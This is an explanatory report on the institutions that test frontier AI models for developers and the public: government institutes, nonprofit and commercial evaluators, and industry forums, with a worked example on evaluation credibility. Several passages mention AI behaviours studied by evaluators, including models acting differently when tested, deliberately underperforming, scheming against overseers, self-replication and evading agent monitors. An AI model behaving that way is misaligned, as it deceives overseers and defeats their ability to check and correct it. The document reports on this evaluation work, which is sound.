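# Bridging institutions between AI developers and the public: how they work, who funds them, and whether they make evaluation results more credible

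## What these institutions are for

A bridging institution stands between the companies that build advanced AI systems and everyone else, and lets outsiders test the companies' claims. Government testing institutes, nonprofit research groups, commercial testing firms and some industry associations all play this role. They exist because the company that trains a model (the developer) usually also tests it, writes up the results and decides when to release it. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study of the tests that developers cite in their public reports, classed 68% of those tests as internal and argued for "stronger bridging institutions".

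### Evaluations and system cards

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. Typically, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), researchers put a series of questions or scenarios to a system and analyse the responses. Some evaluations measure skill in a field such as hacking or biology. Others look for behaviour nobody asked for, such as lying. *Audit Cards* (2025) lists several forms:

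- benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a score;
- red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the system misbehave;
- human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with the system and without it;
- user studies.

Developers use the results to decide how to train and release their models. If a model turns out to be very good at hacking, the developer may train it to refuse certain requests from the general public. If it misbehaves, the developer may disclose the problem or postpone the release.

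"Audit" is also a common term in this field, with a slightly different meaning. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses a system or the organisation behind it, and "verification" for checking whether a specific claim is true. It defines an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines evidence to give assurance that a company's claims are accurate or that the company meets a standard.

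Most readers see evaluation results in a system card, the report that a developer publishes with a new model. These cards can be long and still leave out what a sceptical reader needs. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) counted 122 pages in the card for two Claude models, Opus and Sonnet, including 36 on evaluations of the gravest risks. But NPR found that cards often give little detail on how the testers reached their results, and Brundage and colleagues observe that some cards mention outside evaluators without naming them, so readers don't know whom to ask.

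### Why a developer's own results are hard to trust

At a 2024 workshop, Rumman Chowdhury, head of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, said that in standard practice "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves" (Stanford HAI, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, 2024). This is a problem even if nobody lies, because the developer makes many choices in producing a published number, and each can bias it.

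A project overview from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026) points out that a result describes one specified system under one specified procedure. The system in this sense includes the prompts, settings, tools and safeguards as well as the model, and changing any of them may change the score. The clearest case of a developer exploiting the freedom to change these conditions involves Llama 4, the model family Meta released in 2025. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks.

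Meta had a reason to want high benchmark scores, because they sell models. On a test of dangerous capabilities, a developer is tempted to want a low score, and that temptation is easier to give in to. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of government institutes called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that testers can badly underestimate a model if they do not work at drawing out its abilities, which the field calls "elicitation". So a half-hearted test of whether a model can help build a weapon produces a reassuringly low score, and it is very hard for outsiders to tell whether the model is safe or the testers did not try hard enough.

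Companies also decide what to publish. Brundage and colleagues write that public information rarely reveals the precise test conditions, or whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. They also describe pressure inside companies on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule. Outsiders who suspect any of this can do little about it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, found "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry. A 2026 conference paper listed by the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML) concludes that only developers can report with authority on where their training data came from and what their systems cost.

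Developers know their own models best. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that some claim this lets them get better performance out of a model under test than an outsider could. If they are right, an honest internal test could well be the most accurate one available, but readers cannot tell whether an internal test is honest. Many outside evaluators are free of the developer's conflict of interest but have too little access to judge the risk, so there is a need for evaluators with both access and independence.

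Developers accept part of this. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), their industry association, says that outside assessments may, "in appropriate contexts", help to confirm safety claims, add independence of method and supplement a company's expertise.

### First, second and third parties

The usual terms for who does the testing come from auditing. In a first-party evaluation, the developer tests its own product. In a second-party evaluation, the tester has a contract with the developer. In a third-party evaluation, the tester is outside the company and has no contract with it.

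Researchers define second-party and third-party audits differently, so a firm the developer hires can be a third party in one paper and not in another. In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a second-party audit is done by a contractual counterparty, such as a public agency checking an AI product it is buying. The same paper notes that people disagree over whether a consultant hired by the company counts as a third party. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls the hired consultant an "external" auditor and reserves "third-party" for those the company did not hire, such as regulators and journalists. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) extends "second party" to include a different team at the same company.

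Companies also use "third party" loosely, to cover very different relationships. Stanford HAI reports that at the 2024 workshop, Lama Ahmad of OpenAI sorted the company's "third party" evaluations into three forms: a network of outside red-teamers whom OpenAI recruits, specialist assessment by bodies such as government safety institutes, and independent research, some of which OpenAI funds.

A tester can also depend on a developer without taking its money. METR, a prominent nonprofit evaluator, said in one of its reports that it has an incentive to keep "a cordial relationship with AI companies" because it works with unreleased models and uses AI products without paying for all the computing power. According to NPR, METR says it takes no other payment from the companies. METR is plainly a third party by the contract test, but it could lose this access and computing power if a developer took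 offence.

A further blur arises because the people who write a test and the people who run it need not be the same, a boundary that Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, single out as a difficulty. OpenAI advertised its o3 model at the end of 2024 partly on its score on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI. An outsider's benchmark ought to carry more weight than the company's own. But OpenAI and Epoch AI had a deal, and *The Benchmark Trap* argues that it undermined the conditions for trustworthy benchmarking. (The paper goes on to say that such behaviour invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation, which seems too strong. It weakens the evidence from that benchmark.)

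What a tester is called matters less than the powers it has. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines independent evaluation by such powers. Evaluators must be able to use their own judgement on method and interpretation, and to report their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies their computers and model access. They must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and to keep doing so over time.

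Taking part in a test guarantees none of this. In a 2025 joint testing exercise among government institutes, Kenyan researchers built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, translated test data into Kiswahili, and were credited as co-authors. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise and its main testing. Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran any of the models.

### What a bridging institution does

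*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) proposed giving outside auditors privileged and secured access to a developer's private information so that they could assess whether its claims about safety and security were accurate. A bridging institution does some part of this auditing work.

Before anyone can test a model, somebody has to negotiate access to it, and both sides have secrets to protect. The developer does not want its model or methods to leak. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) stresses that the evaluator also needs to keep its test questions from the developer, because a system that has trained on them may score higher than its abilities justify. An intermediary that both sides trust can hold both sets of secrets.

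Bridging institutions can also support testing less directly, for example by funding it. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members in 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, supports independent research through the AI Safety Fund and runs a voluntary arrangement for members to share information, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025).

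Someone also has to set standards so that results can be compared and reports contain what readers need. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposes a standard for chemical and biological tests, covering what a developer should disclose about what it tested, how it ran the tests and how the results informed its decisions. Someone must also report to the public, which may mean publishing a shortened report while the full text goes to the company's board or a regulator.

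Several kinds of body do this work:

- **Government testing institutes.** Eleven jurisdictions have one or something similar, by the count in *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*. The best known are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Signals in the Noise* (2026) credits UK AISI with showing that the "bridging function" is workable, but notes that it rests on the developers' goodwill and not on any legal duty.
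- **Nonprofit evaluators** such as METR and SecureBio, which tests what models can do in biology, and **commercial evaluators**, which sell testing as a service.
- **Industry forums**, which developers or evaluators set up among themselves. The Frontier Model Forum belongs to the developers and the AI Evaluator Forum to the evaluators.
- **Independent verification organizations**, a newer kind, which a public authority licenses or designates to check AI systems against set criteria.

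*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside testing so far has been done through a model's external interface before release. But in 2026 the heads of leading developers pledged to let evaluators work inside their companies.

### Valid, honest, believed

People who argue about whether to trust an AI test are often arguing about three separate matters.

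One question is whether the test is valid. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science distinguishes construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it claims to measure, from external validity, which is whether results under test conditions carry over to the real world. External validity is especially doubtful because models may behave differently when something in the input suggests a test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR that it is difficult to make sure results are informative outside the specific settings of the test. Outside evaluators face this problem as much as developers do, so independence does not solve it.

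Whether a report is honest is separate from whether the test is any good. By LeCun's account of Llama 4, the benchmarks may have been good and every score real, but readers were misled into thinking a single model had produced them all. It is just as possible for a scrupulous team to report in full on a test that measures nothing useful.

Finally, people may believe a result less than the evidence warrants, or more. Financial auditing has long had the second problem. Brundage and colleagues describe an "expectations gap" between a public that thinks an audit rules out fraud and auditors who promise much less. A result's credibility is how much it *should* change a well-informed reader's beliefs, which can differ a good deal from how much it actually changes people's beliefs.

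### A worked example

Some arithmetic shows what an outside evaluator can add. All the numbers here are invented.

Suppose a reader thinks a safety claim is 80% likely to be true. If the claim is true, the developer will report a pass 98% of the time. If it is false, the developer will still report a pass 70% of the time, through some mixture of weak tests and flattering write-ups. Out of 1,000 such claims, 800 would be true and 200 false, and the developer would report a pass on 784 of the true claims and 140 of the false ones. Since 784 of these 924 passes are for true claims, a pass should raise the reader's belief from 80% to about 85%.

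If 800 of 1,000 claims are true, an outside evaluator that passes 95% of true claims and 30% of false ones will pass 760 true claims and 60 false ones. A claim that passes is then about 93% likely to be true, up from 80% before the evaluation.

| Who reports | Pass if claim is true | Pass if claim is false | Belief after a pass | Belief after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 98% | 70% | 85% | 21% |
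| Outside evaluator | 95% | 30% | 93% | 22% |

By Bayes' theorem in its odds form, a pass multiplies the odds that a claim is true by the rate at which true claims pass divided by the rate at which false claims pass. The reader starts at odds of 4 to 1. A pass from the developer multiplies those odds by 1.4, and a pass from the outside evaluator multiplies them by about 3.2.

All of the gain comes from the outside evaluator being less likely than the developer to pass false claims. It is slightly worse at passing true ones, and even if the developer passed 100% of true claims instead of 98%, a reader's confidence in a claim that passed would still be about 85%. An intermediary therefore adds credibility only by passing a smaller share of false claims. An outside evaluator that passed 70% of them, as the developer does, would leave the reader's confidence at 84%, however independent it was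 on paper.

As the last column shows, a report of a failed evaluation is about equally credible whoever wrote it, because a developer that admits to a problem is speaking against its own interest. Outside evaluators therefore add credibility mainly when the results are good.

That 70% reflects both the test's validity and the developer's honesty. Suppose that out of every 100 false claims, the developer's test misses the problem in 50, and in another 20 the test catches it but the system card leaves it out. An outsider who ran the same test and reported everything would cut the rate of false passes to 50%, which would raise the reader's confidence in the claim to about 89%. Raising it further to 93% would require a better test, which may need deeper access to the model or more time with it.

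A reader's confidence in an evaluated claim depends on how often they believe the evaluator passes true and false claims. Someone who assumes that an evaluator passes only 30% of false claims, when it actually passes 70%, will be 93% confident in a claim that warrants 84% confidence. System cards do not publish these rates, so readers have to guess them from indirect signs, such as who paid the evaluator, what it could see and who had final say over its report.

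## Government testing institutes

In November 2023, the British and American governments each set up an institute to test advanced AI models. Neither institute can demand access to a model or block its release, so both depend on developers to grant access voluntarily. In return, developers get testers with knowledge they lack. For example, testing whether a model could help someone make a pathogen requires a realistic understanding of how that person would do it, and governments keep much of that information secret. A state institute can use this information to design its tests, then share its findings with the developer and as much of them as is safe with the public.

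### How the UK institute tests a model before release

The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes how the institute works. It dates from before February 2025, when the institute was still called the AI Safety Institute, and parts of the process were still being piloted at the time.

Testing starts with a voluntary agreement. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have agreed to share frontier models before deployment, according to a 2026 commentary from CEPA, a Washington think tank. The commentary's author holds a Google Public Policy fellowship. The institute concentrates on models likely to match or beat the best existing ones. It can use the computing power used in training as a rough guide to which models those will be, but concedes that this could miss some risky systems.

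The developer then supplies a model, and the choice of version greatly affects what testers can learn. A version with its safeguards switched on is right for testing whether they hold, but much worse for finding out what the model could do if they failed, because testers first have to get past its refusals. The version people use will also come to differ from the one tested. The institute lists new tools, further training and longer inputs as changes after release that would justify testing again.

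The tests cover four areas: misuse (mainly chemical, biological and cyber), effects on individuals and society, the ability to act autonomously in ways that limit human oversight, and the strength of the safeguards. Testers start from a specific route to harm and design the test around it. If the worry is an inexperienced attacker, for example, the prompts should look like those of an inexperienced person, and testers might take them directly from recordings of such people using AI. The institute uses four methods:

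- **Automated question sets.** A language model grades the answers against a rubric written by experts, and human experts' scores serve to calibrate the grader.
- **Agent tasks.** The model gets software tools and has to complete a long task by itself. Often the task is to find a "flag" hidden somewhere in a target computer system.
- **Expert red-teaming.** Specialists either take the model through the steps of a set scenario, such as a particular crime, or start from a goal like "make a lot of money" and see how far it gets.
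- **Human uplift studies.** Here the comparison group has existing tools such as internet search.

The institute rarely has time to do all of this before a launch, so it tests in tiers, starting with the least demanding tests and moving up only when the results are surprising or worrying.

| Tier | What the testers do | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many areas | A few days, or 1–2 weeks with quality checks and reporting |
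| Standard | Elicitation tailored to the model, new attack strategies, some expert red-teaming | 1–2 weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert red-teaming, possibly human uplift studies | Several weeks |

This saves a great deal of effort, but it makes the whole process depend on the first tier. Suppose the automated tests miss the problem in 30 of every 100 dangerous models (an invented figure). Those 30 models never reach the upper tiers, so at least 30% of dangerous models pass, however good the expert red-teamers are. The institute treats false negatives in the lower tiers as an open scientific question.

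The institute writes its tests in Inspect, a software framework that it built and released as open source. Inspect sends prompts, runs conversations of several turns, gives the model tools, and grades its output. Because anyone can use Inspect, an outsider with access to the same model and questions can rerun a test and check whether the result is similar.

After testing, the institute tells the developer what went wrong, such as which attacks got past the safeguards or which harmful requests the model obeyed. According to CEPA, the institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities before the release of GPT-5 in 2025, and OpenAI fixed them all.

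The institute sometimes publishes its own report of the results, as it did within a week of getting access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous to release. Its findings also appear in developers' system cards. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (2026) notes that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable both list vulnerabilities that UK AISI found. When a finding appears only in a system card, readers get it through the developer and cannot tell what else the institute reported.

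Some secrecy about tests is reasonable. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a post in which Canada's institute argues that evaluators should explain a test's purpose and method but withhold chemical, biological and cyber datasets and details of how to defeat safeguards.

UK AISI does not claim that a model that passes its tests is safe. It says the science is too young for independent evaluations to work as certification. It also says that it has "a long way to go" before it can claim to draw out everything a determined user could get from a model, and that automated tests alone do not justify strong claims. So when a developer announces that UK AISI has tested its model, the reader learns that competent people looked for certain problems for a limited time. Whether that is reassuring depends on what they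 found and how thoroughly they were able to test.

The institute's reach has kept growing. CEPA reports that the institute has tested more than 30 frontier models, and the institute's own 2026 account includes a newly released engineering playbook for other evaluators.

### The American institute

The American institute has had three names in three years. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

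In 2025, before it was renamed, the US AI Safety Institute made an arrangement with Scale AI, a private company. According to Scale, the institute and the company's research lab would design tests together and Scale would run them. Developers of any size could volunteer to have a model tested once, and could choose to share the results with the US institute and its counterparts abroad. Scale argued that without private testers, governments would have to build expensive testing facilities and would probably still not keep up with demand.

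The arrangement had an obvious flaw as a way to make results more credible, because a developer that sees its results before deciding whether to share them can share only the good ones. The subjects Scale named as examples (maths, reasoning and coding) are also ones where developers want high scores to advertise, rather than those where the public most needs someone to check.

In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* quotes him as saying, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." The new centre was to help companies write voluntary standards, make voluntary agreements with developers, run unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, and look for backdoors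 in foreign systems. Critics saw a change in whom it served. In *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, Oduro (2025) contrasts the old institute, whose mission was to work with academics and civil society, with the new centre, whose role is to be "industry's primary point of contact".

In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, building on earlier partnerships that the parties had renegotiated (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*, government testers can examine models before and after release, including in classified settings. Developers frequently hand over versions with reduced or no safeguards so that testers can measure the underlying capabilities. Experts from other agencies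 can join through a task force called TRAINS. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

On paper, this is about as good as voluntary access gets, but events in 2026 showed that little protects CAISI from the government it belongs to. In April the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. In May the Commerce Department took the section on the three new agreements off its website without explanation, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. This account comes from Transformer, which also reports that CAISI had only a peripheral part in the administration's biggest decisions about frontier models that year. CAISI appears to have tested the model days before the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, with little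 effect on the outcome.

By November 2026 the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), presumably because of an executive order in late September. According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the order told agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still describes the centre as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research.

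AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) gives a bleaker picture. Burns's successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since doubled as acting director. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. AP slightly overstates the case when it writes that the centre has stopped publishing its research, since NIST lists a guide to incident readiness that the centre issued under its newest name. But the reports that matter most here, on how particular models performed, have disappeared.

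### Testing across borders

Ten members founded an international network of these institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In late 2025 the network dropped "Safety Institutes" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

If institutes with different interests get the same result on a shared test, that result is harder to attribute to any one government than the result of a national test. The network has published three joint exercises: a pilot in November 2024, one on languages and cybersecurity in February 2025, and one on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) in July 2025. The United States took part in the first two.

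Adan and colleagues used the published reports to record what each member did. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. In the language exercise, Singapore ran the tests for all ten languages on its own platform and wrote the guide for the people judging the answers. Kenya judged and analysed the answers in Kiswahili. In the third exercise, Kenya wrote fraud and phishing tasks but has no recorded model runs. Only one other member outside the leadership contributed new tasks, and Kenya's tasks were scored with the leaders' instruments.

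The division of labour does not simply follow national income. Adan and colleagues found the same pattern for Canada, which translated material and wrote the analyses for Cantonese and Farsi but has no documented model runs in any of the three exercises. Australia ran its own tests in both later exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office ran some in the third. Canada and Kenya may have chosen their roles, and some model runs may have gone unreported.

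This division of work reduces accuracy, however it came about. In the exercise on agents, automated grading was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya had the people best able to notice a bad grade in Kiswahili, but it did not own the grading tools. If one institute runs every test on one platform, a mistake in that platform affects everyone's results, so a report listing ten participants may contain only one independent measurement.

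The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first best-practice document around its July 2026 meeting in Seoul. In it, the network tells evaluators to check automated grading against human judgement on a representative sample. It says they should always score different models' answers in the same way, but need not always prompt the models in the same way, because a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do. If evaluators adjust their prompts or scoring as they go, they should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

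The document deliberately covers only automated tests that somebody else has already written. It leaves out red-teaming, human uplift studies, agents, and how to interpret the results. Roughly speaking, it standardises the bottom tier of the UK's process and leaves the upper two to each institute's judgement. That is a sensible place for new evaluators to begin, because these are probably the first tests they will run. The network says it will give agents particular attention in its next round of guidance.

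### Should the state do the testing?

Advocates of public testers usually argue that they can hold security clearances and do not make money from the models they test, while advocates of private testers argue that they can hire faster, do more tests, and work without close supervision by a minister. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) looked for guidance in nine other areas where somebody has to check a risky product or company, including aircraft, medical software, nuclear cybersecurity, radio devices and company accounts.

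They split each audit into three jobs: developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the security evidence, and the public body only checks the auditors. The difference, on the paper's reading, comes mostly from what it calls "criticality", which is high when:

- the risks are poorly understood;
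- people outside the company could suffer serious harm;
- checking the company's claims is expensive;
- the information involved is sensitive.

Public bodies also do more of the auditing in industries dominated by a few companies, because fewer audits are needed. No public body could check every product in an industry with thousands of them, such as radio devices.

Advanced AI scores high on most of these measures. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that look inside a model or need sensitive information. Private firms under public oversight could test models through their ordinary interface and audit companies' security and management. Because only a handful of companies build the largest models, a public body might be able to manage the number of critical tests, though Stein and colleagues think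 it could need hundreds of staff in a large jurisdiction.

This division of labour is reasonable, but the evidence for it is limited. Stein and colleagues studied nine regimes but did not measure whether any of them worked well. They found that public bodies do more of the checking where criticality is high, and assumed that matching auditors to risk in this way tends to be effective. They also focused on audits that the law requires. No law requires developers to accept audits by UK AISI or CAISSI, so what works for an aviation regulator may not work for an institute that a developer can turn away. The paper's recommendations to regulators include guaranteeing access and considering mandatory audits.

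Political direction plays little part in the comparison. Stein and colleagues define an independent auditor as one that acts in the public interest and has no conflict of interest, such as being chosen or paid by the company it audits. By that definition, public bodies appear to be the most independent auditors available. Yet in 2026 CAISI lost its director, its published agreements and its right to publish model assessments, even though the companies it assessed did not pay it at any point that year. A state may also have a commercial stake. Oduro reports that the Commerce Department wants the centre to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. NIST's list of the centre's work includes an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. That evaluation may have been fair, but readers outside the United States have reason to be cautious when an American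 agency with that brief evaluates a foreign competitor's model.

Britain's institute is close to its government too. Its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. So far this closeness seems to have brought it influence, and it has continued to publish. AP reports that some people in Washington make a similar argument, that bringing the centre closer to the president could give it more prominence and perhaps more money. That may be right, but if the centre could not publish, its work would be useful mainly to the president.

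The case for private testers is stronger on capacity, though not overwhelming. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told Congress that the government struggles to recruit testers who could earn far more in industry. But UK AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff and several times its budget, which shows that a government can build a large team if it wants one. Even CAISI, though small, has some of the strongest technical people in Washington, according to Transformer. Private testers have more freedom from ministers, but they can depend on the companies instead. AP notes that companies can limit an outside firm's access or stop using it altogether.

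Testers with security clearance can run the most realistic tests of whether a model helps with weapons, but they are the least able to say publicly what happened. Although such tests may be very useful to a government deciding what to do, they give everyone else little reason to change their minds.

The earlier worked example gives some support for having both a public and a private tester evaluate each model. In that example, a pass from one outside evaluator raised a reader's confidence in a safety claim from 80% to about 93%. A pass from a second evaluator with the same error rates would raise it to about 98% if the two made their mistakes independently, but would add nothing if they always made the same mistakes. Public and private testers are at least under different pressures, since public testers have to worry about ministers and private ones about clients. They lose much of that advantage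 if they run the same tests on the same restricted version of a model. Scale AI's plan for a single set of jointly designed tests, run once and shared with every institute, would have removed most of it.

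## Nonprofit evaluators, commercial evaluators and industry forums

Few organisations outside government test advanced AI models for serious dangers. Each tends to specialise in one kind of danger and needs the developer's agreement to see a model before release. Other bodies connect developers or evaluators with one another, or work on common standards, but do no testing themselves.

### The evaluators

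METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is probably the best known of the nonprofits. Its founder, Beth Barnes, left OpenAI in the summer of 2022 after three years as a researcher there. She told TIME that she thought a neutral third party should develop evaluations. She also described herself as one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees, and expected to be more effective outside the company. METR began as ARC Evals, part of the safety nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and became independent under its present name in December 2023.

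METR first asked whether a model could replicate itself by earning money, buying computing power and using it to run more copies. The researchers helped each model as much as they could by searching for the prompts that got the best performance, supplying useful tools, and training the model further on component skills such as searching through large numbers of files. If a model with all this help came nowhere near replicating itself, METR could be fairly confident that the released version would not manage it either. Barnes expected that confidence to shrink as models improved, which makes sense because the argument only works when the model fails by a wide margin.

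METR now studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. One of its main measures is a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it completes with a success rate of about 50%, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR also looks at whether agents might do things that nobody intended, and whether anyone would notice. The 2026 entries in METR's *Updates* include pre-release evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, reviews of Anthropic's own risk reports, and stress tests of the systems OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their agents.

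Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model pursues its own goals while hiding them from the people overseeing it. The Frontier Model Forum describes Apollo's methods as informed by interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about practical problems in virus research, with original photographs and microscope images, so a model has to troubleshoot an experiment rather than rely on textbook facts. Transluce, another nonprofit, builds tools for studying how AI systems behave.

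Commercial firms sell related services. Irregular specialises in security and has published an assessment of GPT-5. Vals AI runs benchmarks based on professional work in fields such as law and finance. These benchmarks are more useful for choosing a model to buy than for assessing catastrophic risks.

### From scoping to system card

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company works with outside testers and includes excerpts from its contracts. Because OpenAI wrote the account, readers can use it to learn the procedure but not to judge how well it works.

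An independent evaluation begins with a choice of risk areas, which for GPT-5 included long autonomous tasks, scheming and deception, planning laboratory experiments, and offensive hacking. The outside team chooses its own method and is expected to produce a claim about a particular capability. It signs a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI offers every tester payment or free use of its models, though some decline the offer. OpenAI says that no payment depends on the results.

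OpenAI then gives the team secure access to early versions of the model and shows it some internal results. If a test requires it, the team may also get a version with fewer safeguards or see the reasoning the model writes before answering. That reasoning may reveal that a model is deliberately underperforming when its answers don't.

Evaluators also have to keep secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, what the unreleased model can do and when the evaluation will happen, and they refer to the model by a codename. This is a burden for a small nonprofit. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

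After the tests, OpenAI usually puts a summary in the system card. The evaluator may also publish a longer report, as METR and Irregular did for GPT-5 and Apollo did for an earlier model, o1, but OpenAI must approve the text first. OpenAI says it checks for confidential information and factual errors, but the contract excerpt requires written approval before any publication and does not limit OpenAI's reasons for refusing. Readers can't tell how many reports, if any, OpenAI has turned down.

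The definition of confidential information covers the outputs of any model or model version that OpenAI has not released by the time the evaluator wants to publish. On a plain reading, a result from an early version, or from one without safeguards, stays confidential after launch unless OpenAI agrees otherwise. Another excerpt lets researchers publish noncommercial findings from the generally available version without approval. An evaluator under those terms could repeat its tests after launch, but only with the model's safeguards in place, so it might not be able to show what the model could do without them.

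OpenAI uses two other kinds of outside assessment. One is a methodology review, in which outsiders check the company's work without repeating it. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI tested whether an attacker could retrain it to be dangerous in biology or hacking. It did the retraining itself, because few outsiders have the equipment, and spent several weeks showing its methods and results to external assessors. OpenAI adopted some of the changes they recommended and published a list of these, with its reasons for rejecting the rest. This is one of the more informative outside assessments because readers can see where the assessors and the company disagreed.

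In the other kind, subject-matter experts probe the model. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI asked biologists to try their own scenarios on a model trained to answer every request, however harmful. The biologists then scored how much the model would help someone like themselves and a novice. This is cheaper than a human uplift study, but it provides much weaker evidence about novices because it records what experts think a novice could do with the answers, without testing any novices.

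All of this happens shortly before a launch, at the developer's invitation. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR called its early work with Anthropic and OpenAI informal pilots and said it had no formal commitments of access. In a January 2025 post, METR also argued that testing before public release does not manage the risk adequately, since a model can be dangerous while only its developer is using it.

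### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. According to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), new members must show that they can build or deploy frontier models at scale, have a track record on safety, and intend to contribute. The board listed in that report has one executive from each of the six companies and nobody from an evaluator.

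In March 2025 the members signed an agreement to share three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities, such as a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards;
- threats, such as evidence about who is trying to break into or tamper with models;
- capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help with weapons or hacking, or to act autonomously.

This is useful to the companies, because a trick that defeats one company's safeguards may well defeat another's, but it does much less for the public. The Forum's mandate is to share information among industry, civil society and government, but only the member companies signed the agreement, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* notes that very few details of how it works are public. Some of this secrecy protects users, since publishing a working attack before the flaw is fixed would put them at risk. The companies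 also worry about competition law, which restricts what rivals may tell each other. Anthropic has asked American regulators to clarify which kinds of safety cooperation they would allow.

The Forum's August 2025 report on outside assessment gives three purposes for it, which contribute to credibility in quite different ways.

**Confirmation** means checking the developer's work, for example by rerunning the tests, reviewing their design, or examining whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusion. Rerunning tests can expose coding errors or show that a small change in the prompts changes the score, but it requires a nearly identical model and complete records of the original procedure, which the Forum admits are often hard to get. **Robustness** means applying a different method, either the assessor's own tests or an attempt to break the safeguards. **Supplementation** means lending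 the developer expertise or staff that it lacks.

As in the earlier worked example, rerunning the developer's test can expose problems that the system card left out. But finding problems that the test itself missed requires a better test or a review that identifies the flaw in the existing one. Supplementation may also produce a better test, and so a safer model, but readers still rely on the developer to report the results.

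The Forum describes its members' practices without prescribing any. It says that outside assessment can complement internal processes but cannot replace them, and that assessors should get only the minimum information they need. It also says that open-ended assessments under "robustness" can involve a company's own staff, if they are sufficiently independent of the team that did the original testing. A separate internal team may catch honest mistakes, but it does little to reassure readers who distrust the company.

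### The evaluators' forum and AVERI

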